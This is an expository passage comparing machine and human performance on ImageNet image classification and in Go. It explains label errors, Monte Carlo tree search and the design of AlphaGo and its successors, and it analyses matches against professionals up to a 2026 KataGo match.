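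Five volunteers are too few to estimate an average for untrained people, but they give an idea of the spread. The weakest had about the same error rate as the runner-up in the 2012 contest (26.2 per cent), and the strongest about the same as the 2013 winner (11.7 per cent). AlexNet, at 15.3 per cent, was already better than the median volunteer. Whether machines overtook people in 2012, in 2015 or later therefore depends largely on which people they are compared with.

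AI Impacts used the scores to estimate how quickly machines passed through the human range. It estimated that they took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three, from 2012 to 2015, to pass a trained one. Such rapid progress would support the view that AI systems move quickly from clearly worse than people to clearly better. But the upper end of the human range here is Karpathy's score, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well highly talented and trained people would do, because hardly anyone practises the task. If the upper end were instead 3 per cent, Karpathy's estimate for a group of experts, machines might not have passed it until 2017, when SENet reached 2.25 per cent.

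### Five trained labellers and a different way of scoring

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and criticised both standard measures. Top-1 accuracy penalises a program for answering "gown" when the gown is in the foreground and the label is "picket fence". Top-5 accuracy makes some distinctions trivial because, for example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and a program that cannot tell them apart can list all five.

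In their multi-label scoring, a person or network gives one answer, which counts as correct if it fits anything in the photograph. To decide which answers fit, three of the researchers spent three months judging 182,597 different answers that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 images. Roughly 18 per cent of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct answer.

The five labellers were members of the research team. They trained for about two months on other photographs, including drills on dogs, insects and monkeys with immediate feedback. They wrote a 400-page guide on how to tell similar categories apart and had a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience check difficult cases. During the test, they could look at 100 example pictures for each category, compared with Karpathy's 13. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs over four weeks, which took a median of 36 hours. Half the photographs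 came from ImageNet and half from a newly collected set. The people did equally well on both sets, while the networks did worse on the new one.

The table gives the accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The best network, FixRes, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as on ImageNet.

| | All photographs | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
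| Labeller A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

Over all categories, the best network of 2020 was roughly level with the trained labellers. Labeller E's lead of 1.8 points has a p-value of 0.037, but this overstates the evidence, since the researchers picked the best of five people after the test. Shankar and colleagues' abstract describes the latest networks as "on par" with the best labeller, which seems safer. The result for 2015 is much clearer. According to Shankar and colleagues, the five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. The same generation of networks had looked equal to a trained person when compared with Karpathy's baseline, which allowed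 five guesses and used the original labels.

The labellers also decided which answers were acceptable, which is one reason for caution. After the test, they judged human answers that no network had given, and they added labels to 531 of the 2,000 photographs. To limit bias, they mixed in randomly chosen network answers and were not allowed to look up their own answers. Labellers A, B and C had also seen the test images during the original review, more than six months earlier. This doesn't seem to have helped them much, since D and E had never seen the images and did about as well or better.

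### Wrong labels and learned habits

The human baseline also depends on how accurate the labels are. Later researchers found many more wrong labels than the contest's organisers had, but they studied the validation images, not the test images, and defined an error differently.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the largest of these efforts. Six networks proposed labels for each of the 50,000 validation images. Where all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. The original labels agreed with the new ones on 90.02 per cent of the images that had any. If the images without an accepted label also count as errors, 15.7 per cent of the original labels were wrong.

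*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an automatic method to flag images whose labels a trained network gives a low probability. Crowd workers checked the flagged images and confirmed label errors in 6 per cent of the set. Experts then examined a sample of the unflagged images and found errors in about 16 per cent of them. Because unflagged images made up 89 per cent of the set, their errors add about 14 points, bringing the estimated error rate for the whole set close to 20 per cent.

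The complete relabelling by Volkov and colleagues in 2026 puts the share at about 12 per cent. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds that the new labels of 2020 and 2026 agree for only 86 per cent of the images on whether the original label was right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a comparison of the relabelling studies, mentions duplicate photographs in the data set whose copies each have a different label, so no answer for them could be reliably right.

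If 11 or 12 per cent of the labels on Karpathy's photographs were also wrong, at least 165 photographs would have been mislabelled. He missed only 76 in total, so his five guesses must then often have included the wrong label. This is quite possible, because many wrong labels name something similar to what is in the picture, such as a closely related snake. His score, like the networks', would then measure agreement with the data set more than correctness.

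Networks have an advantage at matching ImageNet's labels, since they train on over a million pictures labelled by the same procedure. Beyer and colleagues demonstrate this with photographs labelled "desktop computer". Most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that recognised everything but chose one correct object at random would match the label about 30 per cent of the time. Two of the leading networks matched it 71 per cent of the time. They had evidently learned which object ImageNet's makers tended to name, which a person can hardly learn from 13 example pictures. This advantage probably did not decide the 2014 contest, because allowing five guesses reduces the problem and GoogLeNet made twice as many errors as Karpathy on pictures with many objects. But it inflates later top-1 scores, which allow only one guess. Among the weaker half of the networks that Beyer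 and colleagues tested, each additional point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Two of the networks that Beyer and colleagues tested agreed with the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did, at 90.5 per cent against 90.0. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose among candidate labels for 10,000 photographs. The study found that non-experts could largely no longer tell the best networks' answers from the data set's own labels. Many answers that had counted as mistakes were also correct. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, experts reviewed the mistakes that remained in 2022. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises such work as finding that nearly half of the apparent errors were valid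 alternative labels, while about 40 per cent were errors that a human reviewer could readily spot.

### Better at dog breeds or better at seeing

The evidence that networks outperform people is strongest for fine-grained categories, such as dog breeds. Shankar and colleagues balanced their test of 1,000 ImageNet photographs across the categories, so about 118 showed dogs. The accuracies with and without dogs imply that FixRes identified the breed correctly in roughly 92 per cent of these photographs, and the five labellers in between 75 and 87 per cent. FixRes therefore beat the best labeller by only about six photographs. The labellers were researchers with two months of training, and the dog-show judge who advised them did not take the test, so the result does not show that networks identify breeds better than experts do.

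On inanimate objects, by contrast, all five people beat the best network. The best person's error rate was 0.9 per cent, against the network's 5.0 per cent. Ten of the 2,000 photographs were misclassified by all five people, and these showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27 photographs, of which 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail. Karpathy's errors six years earlier showed the same pattern, even though the networks had improved greatly in between. The Microsoft team had expected this in 2015, pointing out that anyone can see that a komondor is a dog but few people know the breed, and that its network still failed on pictures of spotlights that people understand from the context.

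In 2020, the claim that machines had become better at seeing in general did not hold for cups and nails. It is harder to determine whether it holds on ImageNet today. EVA-02's 96.9 per cent on undisputed images looks close to labeller E's 97.3, but the photographs and the scoring rules were different. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds that 61 per cent of the images that 66 networks all get wrong are mislabelled, and that only about 200 of the 50,000 validation images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the networks recognises. Human annotators are no longer a reliable standard either. When Volkov and colleagues showed their trained annotators difficult images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had disagreed with them, the annotators accepted the model's answer in about half the cases.

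## How AlphaGo and its successors work

For decades, Go programs lacked a quick way to judge an unfinished position. AlphaGo's makers solved this by putting convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest, inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, explores promising moves more often than others and averages the results of the lines of play that follow each one.

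### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can estimate who is ahead in a Go position without any knowledge of strategy. It plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, which is called a playout or rollout, and scores the final position by the rules. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The average becomes accurate slowly. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, slides about his Go program, Coulom estimates that a precision of one percentage point requires about 10,000 playouts. Random opponents also miss obvious replies, so a crude threat looks stronger than it is.

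In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom combined playouts with a stored tree of positions. At first the tree contains only the current position. In each simulation, the program starts there, chooses a move at every stored position it reaches, and plays at random once it leaves the tree. It then adds a new position at the edge of the tree and updates the number of games and the total result for every stored position on the path. The next simulation uses the new totals to choose moves, so promising branches receive more simulations and grow deeper.

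Some earlier programs had permanently discarded moves whose first playouts went badly. Coulom considered this dangerous, because a move can look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it. Crazy Stone gave each move i a chance of selection proportional to

exp( −2.4 × (μ₀ − μᵢ) / √(2 × (σ₀² + σᵢ²)) ) + ε

where μ₀ is the estimated result of the best move, μᵢ that of move i, σ² the uncertainty of each estimate and ε a small constant that keeps the chance above zero. Suppose the best move leads to a win by 5 points on average and another to a win by 3, with an uncertainty of 1 for each. The second move then gets about 9 per cent as many simulations as the first. If the uncertainties were larger, it would get more.

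Coulom also had to decide how to value a position from the moves below it. The average of their values is too low, since it includes playouts through moves a good player would avoid. The maximum is too high, because after a few playouts the best-looking move is usually the luckiest. In Coulom's tests, the average was 3.3 points too low after 128 simulations and the maximum 37 points too high. After 262,144 simulations, the errors shrank to 0.6 and 0.3 points. Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted from the average towards the maximum as simulations accumulated.

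Coulom's program won the gold medal for 9 × 9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad, but it lost most of its games to GNU Go, a conventional program, winning 25 per cent with four minutes per game, 32 per cent with eight and 36 per cent with sixteen. Coulom wrote that searching one tree for the whole position "does not seem reasonable" on the full 19 × 19 board. But his later history, *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, records that MoGo, another program of this kind, won on that board in 2007.

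Later programs often used a simpler selection rule, called UCB, at every position in the tree:

score of move i = Wᵢ / Nᵢ + c × √( log t / Nᵢ )

Here Wᵢ is the number of wins after move i, Nᵢ the number of playouts through it, t the number of playouts through all moves and c a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves with few playouts. The program always follows the move with the highest score. Under this rule, it can value a position by the plain average of its playout results, because the best move eventually receives nearly all the playouts and dominates the average.

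In a review of the method, Couëtoux (2013) calls Go its first major success. But UCB treats all untried moves alike, which wastes many playouts in a game with as many legal moves as Go. Programmers narrowed the choice with libraries of local patterns. Coulom used about 30,000 of them.

### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

AlphaGo replaced the pattern libraries with a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, and added a value network, which estimates who will win from a position. Both take the board as input in the form of a 19 × 19 image with 48 layers, where a colour photograph has three. The layers show, among other things, where the stones are, how many empty points surround each group and whether a ladder works. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens capture on every move, sometimes across the whole board.

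Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict human moves. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server, and kept one million of these for testing. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. The most accurate version predicted 57.0 per cent of the test moves, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network from another group.

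The network AlphaGo used in its matches had an accuracy of 55.4 per cent. The most accurate network was larger and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. When both played without search, it beat the match network in 69 per cent of games. However, it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, so a search could examine far fewer positions. AlphaGo with the larger network won only 5 per cent of its games against AlphaGo with the match network.

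In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program changed the weights according to

change in weights ∝ z × (slope of log p(a|s) with respect to the weights)

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a it played in position s, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game becomes slightly more likely, including the weak ones. Weak moves still become rarer overall, since they occur more often in lost games. After one day of this training, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent against Pachi, an open-source MCTS program of amateur 2-*dan* strength.

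AlphaGo played better when its search used the weaker, imitative network instead of the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people play a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. A search benefits from variety because it can check the alternatives. The stronger network instead produced games for training the value network.

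When the value network was trained on human games, it memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million self-play games and trained it on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the memorising had almost stopped. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the strong policy network, and it took about 15,000 times less computation.

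AlphaGo also kept playouts, using a small program that chose moves from local patterns. This program predicted only 24.2 per cent of human moves but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

### One selection step in numbers

AlphaGo's search chooses the move with the highest sum of Q and u. Q is the average result of the simulations through that move so far, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The bonus u is

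u = c × P × √(simulations through all moves) / (1 + N)

where P, the prior, is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations through it so far, and c is a constant that Silver and colleagues set at 5. The bonus gives an untried move a large share of attention only if the policy network considers it likely, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

For example, suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Since 5 × √100 = 50, the bonus for each move is 50 × P / (1 + N). The table shows four of the legal moves.

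| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The next simulation follows B. A has the better average value, but the search has explored B much less than its prior probability warrants. The search does not try D yet because the policy network assigns it a probability near zero.

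The simulation repeats this choice at each position below B until it reaches the edge of the tree. AlphaGo evaluates that last position in two ways and combines them:

evaluation = ½ × (value network's estimate) + ½ × (result of one playout)

If the value network gives 0.30 and the playout ends in a loss (−1), the evaluation is −0.35. B's average then falls from 0.10 to (25 × 0.10 − 0.35) / 26 = 0.08. B's total of 0.64 is still higher than A's 0.55, so the next simulation tries B again. If later evaluations of B are also low, its average and bonus both fall, and the search returns to A.

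When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has simulated most often. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, since a rarely tried move can have a high average by luck. If the most simulated move doesn't also have the highest average, the version used in matches searches longer.

AlphaGo runs many simulations at once, with the playouts on CPUs and the neural networks on GPUs. To stop the simulations from all following the same path, the program temporarily counts each unfinished one as three lost games. In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov, compensating with better selection and evaluation of positions.

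### Removing one part at a time

Silver and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaGo contributed by building versions without that part. All versions ran on the same machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and had five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used pattern-based move probabilities instead. The ratings are on an Elo scale anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908.

| Version | Elo |
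|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only, with search | 1,457 |

The best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had ratings of 1,929 and 1,888. A 230-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 79 per cent and roughly one amateur rank on KGS.

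The full program's lead came from combining its three parts. Removing any one of them lowered its rating by 474 to 813 points, though every two-part version still rated above Crazy Stone. The policy network mattered most in this test, and the value network, the most novel part, mattered less than the older technique of playouts. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network and playouts complement each other because the network approximates the outcome of strong play, whereas playouts give exact results for weaker play.

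The ratings summarise many results and do not fit every pairing. The version without the value network was rated 239 points above the one without playouts, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 80 per cent between them, but it won only 61 per cent of their games. The order of these two versions is therefore less certain than the lead of the full program, which won at least 95 per cent of its games against each of the others.

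Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77 per cent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 per cent against Zen and 99 per cent against Pachi. AlphaGo kept White's 7.5 points of compensation in these games, which made the handicap somewhat smaller than usual. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. It reached a rating of 3,140 and won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version.

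*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay from the day before the match with the Korean champion Lee Sedol, claims that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without search. The ratings contradict this. The policy network alone was rated about 400 points below Crazy Stone and won only 8 per cent of their games. The copy improved by self-play won 80 per cent of its games against the original, which corresponds to a gain of about 240 points and would still leave it below both Crazy Stone and Zen.

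AlphaGo depended on human games, on features designed by people who knew Go, and on a sequence of separate training stages. Brundage points out that the comparisons left open how much of its strength came from the KGS games. Nobody could tell until DeepMind trained a version without them.

### AlphaGo Zero: the search as teacher

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Its input was the current position of the stones and their positions over the preceding moves. It used no playouts, and a single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v.

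The training works because a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records the share that went to each move. These shares, written π, become the training target for the network's probabilities. The winner of the finished game, z, becomes the target for its value. The network thus learns to immediately give an answer that previously took 1,600 simulations. Its better guesses then guide the next search, which produces still better targets.

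Gradient descent minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last term discourages large weights and so reduces memorising.

In the position from the earlier table, the 100 simulations divided 70, 25 and 5 among moves A, B and C, so π is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. The middle term of the loss is therefore −(0.70 × log 0.50 + 0.25 × log 0.30 + 0.05 × log 0.05) = 0.94. Its lowest possible value is 0.75, which the network would reach by matching π exactly, so training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. If the network had estimated the position's value at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would also raise that estimate.

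The rules determine who won each game, and this loop uses those results to correct the value estimates on which the search depends. If the targets came only from the network and its search, a wrong evaluation could persist indefinitely.

Self-play can also become too uniform, since a program that always chooses the move it rates highest learns nothing about the others. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero picked moves at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of simulations each had received. It also mixed random noise into the network's prior move probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25 per cent. A new network began generating training games only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best. Chance typically shifts the result of 400 games between equally strong players by about 2.5 percentage points,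 so this threshold filtered out most lucky wins.

### Games, days and ratings

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the 2016 version that had beaten Lee after several months of training. After 72 hours, the two played 100 games with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won all 100, using 4 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks (TPUs) against the older version's 48. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 very probably leads by at least 600 Elo points, though the exact difference can't be calculated from a perfect score.

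For the second run, DeepMind used a network twice as deep and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Version | Human games in training | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
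| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| Its network alone, no search | No | – | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also won a separate match against AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This was close to the 87 per cent win rate that its 327-point rating lead predicts, even though the match allowed two hours per player and the tournament allowed five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero still depended on search, without which its final network rated 2,130 points lower, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

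In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2017) called AlphaGo Zero "arguably the strongest Go player in history". It was certainly stronger than earlier versions. Its Elo rating of 5,185 is weaker evidence of how it would do against people, because the rating comes from games between programs, most of them closely related.

In the experiment that best isolates the effect of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on the KGS games alone. It predicted 60.4 per cent of the human moves in its test set, more than any earlier network, and was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting the winners of professional games. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Among the networks trained on human moves in 2016, the better predictors had also been the stronger players, but that pattern did not hold here, probably because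 AlphaGo Zero had learned to play in ways that people do not.

The match against AlphaGo Master is weaker evidence on this point. Master had the same type of network and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features and playouts. AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins therefore can't show which of these differences helped it.

In another controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same self-play games. Replacing ordinary convolutional layers with residual blocks, which Microsoft's researchers had developed for the ImageNet contest, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points predicts a win rate of 97 per cent. The gain from residual blocks is some of the best evidence from these years that deep-learning methods are general, since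 a design made for classifying photographs also improved play in Go.

The training games also show the order in which the program learned different skills. After three hours, it greedily captured stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games reflected the basics of territory and of which groups survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and later came to prefer new variations. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but the program learned them much later. The original AlphaGo had received the outcome of ladders as part of its input.

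### AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

AlphaGo Zero still had several features specific to Go. For example, a Go board looks the same after a rotation or reflection, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced two months later, dropped this step and the 55 per cent test for new networks. It uses the same loss function as AlphaGo Zero but scores a draw as 0, between −1 for a defeat and +1 for a win (Silver, 2017, preprint).

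The final paper, Silver (2018), covers AlphaZero, which was trained for 700,000 steps on each of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and both AlphaGo Lee and the three-day AlphaGo Zero in Go. The same method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own network, trained from scratch.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows from a move. Google DeepMind's MuZero searches without the rules. It instead learns to predict the next reward, the value and the likely moves after each imagined action, which is the information it needs for planning. This made the approach usable for Atari games, whose rules the program is not given. MuZero still has to learn from experience in the real game.

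KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, reached top strength with a small fraction of the computation that comparable programs had needed. A game's result gives the network little information about which part of the board decided the game, so Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of every point. In self-play, the program runs only a short search for most moves, which lets it finish more games per hour. It runs a full search for a random minority of moves and uses the results as training targets for the policy. Wu also gave the network some information about Go that AlphaGo Zero had done without, including information about ladders. Predicting who owns each point makes no sense in chess, so KataGo's efficiency came partly from reversing the earlier move towards generality.

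### What the method needs

AlphaGo Zero received no human games and no advice on strategy, but Silver and colleagues list the knowledge it did receive, which qualifies the phrase "without human knowledge" in their paper's title. The program had the complete rules, the legal moves in each position and a scoring procedure. Its makers matched the network to the shape of the board and used the symmetries of Go. They also took the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. Anyone applying the method to another game has to replace these items.

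The search uses the rules to work out what follows from each move, though MuZero showed that a network can learn this. The rules also determine who has won. A clear result that is easy to compute and hard to dispute is much easier to find in board games than in medicine, where a treatment's effects may take years to appear, or in essay writing, where readers disagree.

Simulation also has to be fast. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each self-play move. At 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of its three-day run would have taken over nine years one after another, so DeepMind played more than a thousand at once. With 1,600 simulations per move, the program examined over a trillion continuations. If each had required a one-second physical trial, a single machine would have needed about 37,000 years.

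Go is also convenient because both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games of this kind, but note that closely related algorithms first developed for games later worked in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. MCTS had already spread from Go to scheduling and other planning problems before AlphaGo. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the signal that techniques for real scientific problems had arrived.

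Before most of these programs appeared, Brundage described AlphaGo and the Atari agents as "general approaches for building narrow systems", and thought that progress on those did not imply much progress on systems that are themselves general. AlphaZero fits this description because DeepMind could reuse the training method for chess with few changes, but the finished chess program gained nothing from the one that played Go. Brundage also pointed out that researchers with long experience of computer Go had chosen AlphaGo's components and training stages. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but many of the same researchers designed it.

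## Matches between Go programs and professional players

Comparing a Go program with human players requires games against people, since games between programs show only which program is stronger. A public match also settles several things that the ImageNet comparison with Karpathy left open. Both sides play under rules and time limits agreed beforehand, and the human player has trained since childhood and has money and a reputation at stake. The main weakness is that a match usually has only three to five games. Professionals also normally prepare by studying an opponent's past games, but in most of these matches they had no chance to study the program.

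The table gives the main matches, with the program's wins first.

| Date | Program and opponent | Handicap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone, Yoshio Ishida | Program received 4 stones | 1–0 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone, Norimoto Yoda | Program received 4 stones | 1–0 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo, Fan Hui | None | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol | None | 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master, professionals online | None | 60–0 |
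| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie | None | 3–0 |
| December 2019 | HanDol, Lee Sedol | Program gave 2 stones in two games, none in one | 2–1 |
| July 2026 | KataGo, Shin Jin-seo | Program gave 2 stones | 1–2 |

### Crazy Stone and Fan Hui

Crazy Stone's two wins show that, just before AlphaGo, a program with four extra stones could beat a 9-*dan* professional in a single game. Ishida was 64 and long past his best years, so the first win in particular is weak evidence of how programs would have done against the top players of the time.

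AlphaGo played Fan Hui without a handicap at DeepMind's London office. They played five formal games, with an hour per player plus overtime, and five informal games with only 30-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won the informal games three to two. The two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match, so nobody could choose the more flattering series afterwards, but AlphaGo's two losses in the informal games are still evidence about its strength. If the players were equally strong, AlphaGo would win all five formal games about once in 32 matches, and at least eight of the ten games overall about once in 18.

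Both Fan and the match referee, Toby Manning, had expected Fan to win. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan recalls that fighting more after he lost the first game did not help, and he compares the program to a wall. Before the next match, against Lee Sedol, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on Lee, while Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50 per cent chance. In *8 years later*, Lee Sedol (2024) admits that he took the invitation for a casual experiment and expected an easy victory. The only AlphaGo games he could study were those against Fan, and the program had improved greatly in the five months since.

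### Lee Sedol and moves 37 and 78

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours of thinking time per player and a prize of one million dollars. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, though two of the moves became better known than the score.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Go players count lines from the edge. Stones on the third line are good for securing territory along the edge, and stones on the fourth for gaining influence towards the centre. Professionals usually played a shoulder hit from the fourth line against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played it from the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which offered Lee more territory along the edge than traditional teaching considered acceptable but gained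 AlphaGo influence in the centre. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones in the centre, where Black's position had looked solid. The stone created several threats at once. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but that its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87. If move 79 was the mistake, a better reply existed, so Lee's move was hard to answer but did not force a win.

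Google DeepMind gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for both AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and its opponent's move 78 in the fourth. This is the policy network's estimate of how likely a strong human player was to choose the move, not of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. AlphaGo played move 37 despite the low estimate because its search found that the lines after it turned out well. The low estimate for move 78 probably hurt AlphaGo, since its search spends little time on replies it rates as improbable. The two moves show that AlphaGo could depart from the human games it had learned from but still depended on them to predict an opponent's moves.

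### How much a 4–1 score shows

The table shows how often AlphaGo would win a five-game match 4–1 if it had the same chance of winning each game, whatever happened in the others.

| AlphaGo's chance in each game | Lead in Elo points | Probability of a 4–1 win |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −147 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 16% |
| 70% | 147 | 36% |
| 80% | 241 | 41% |
| 90% | 382 | 33% |
| 99% | 798 | 5% |

The score fits a narrow advantage for AlphaGo almost as well as an overwhelming one, and the two players were quite possibly equal in strength. A 95 per cent confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning each game runs from 28 to more than 99 per cent. But the match refuted the expectation that Lee would win easily. A player with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game would lose four or more out of five only about once in 2,000 matches.

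The next version, AlphaGo Master, played many more games. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, it won 60 out of 60 against professionals on Asian Go servers. A program with a 95 per cent chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than once in 20 attempts, so Master's average chance was very probably higher. This is the strongest statistical evidence in the series, but the games were played under the least rigorous conditions. Most allowed well under a minute per move, which favours a machine. The players also had nothing at stake, and DeepMind did not at first reveal that they were playing AlphaGo.

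In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, with three hours for each player. Ke was ranked first in the world, unlike Lee in 2016. AlphaGo won all three games. It won the first by only half a point, but it maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so the narrow win does not show that the two were close in strength. Three wins alone would be weak evidence, since a player no stronger than Ke would win all three games one time in eight. Together with the online games, they leave little doubt that AlphaGo was superhuman at Go under normal match conditions by mid-2017. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, so no professional could prepare for a rematch.

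### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in July 2026

KataGo removed that obstacle because anyone can download it. Professionals train with it every day, and Korean television uses it to show viewers who is ahead. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, after months of preparation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that he was to receive 50 million won (about $33,000) for each game and another 50 million won for each win, plus a car if he won at least two.

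Shin had two handicap stones, and KataGo, playing White, received only half a point of compensation. Since Black would have moved first anyway, two stones are worth about one and a half extra moves, or roughly 18 points. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours plus 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during his turns.

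The time limit probably mattered less than it seems. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin said that 20 seconds are enough for KataGo to find its best move every time. While preparing with a two-stone handicap, he had failed to beat even weaker versions of the program that had less time. KataGo can reportedly calculate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

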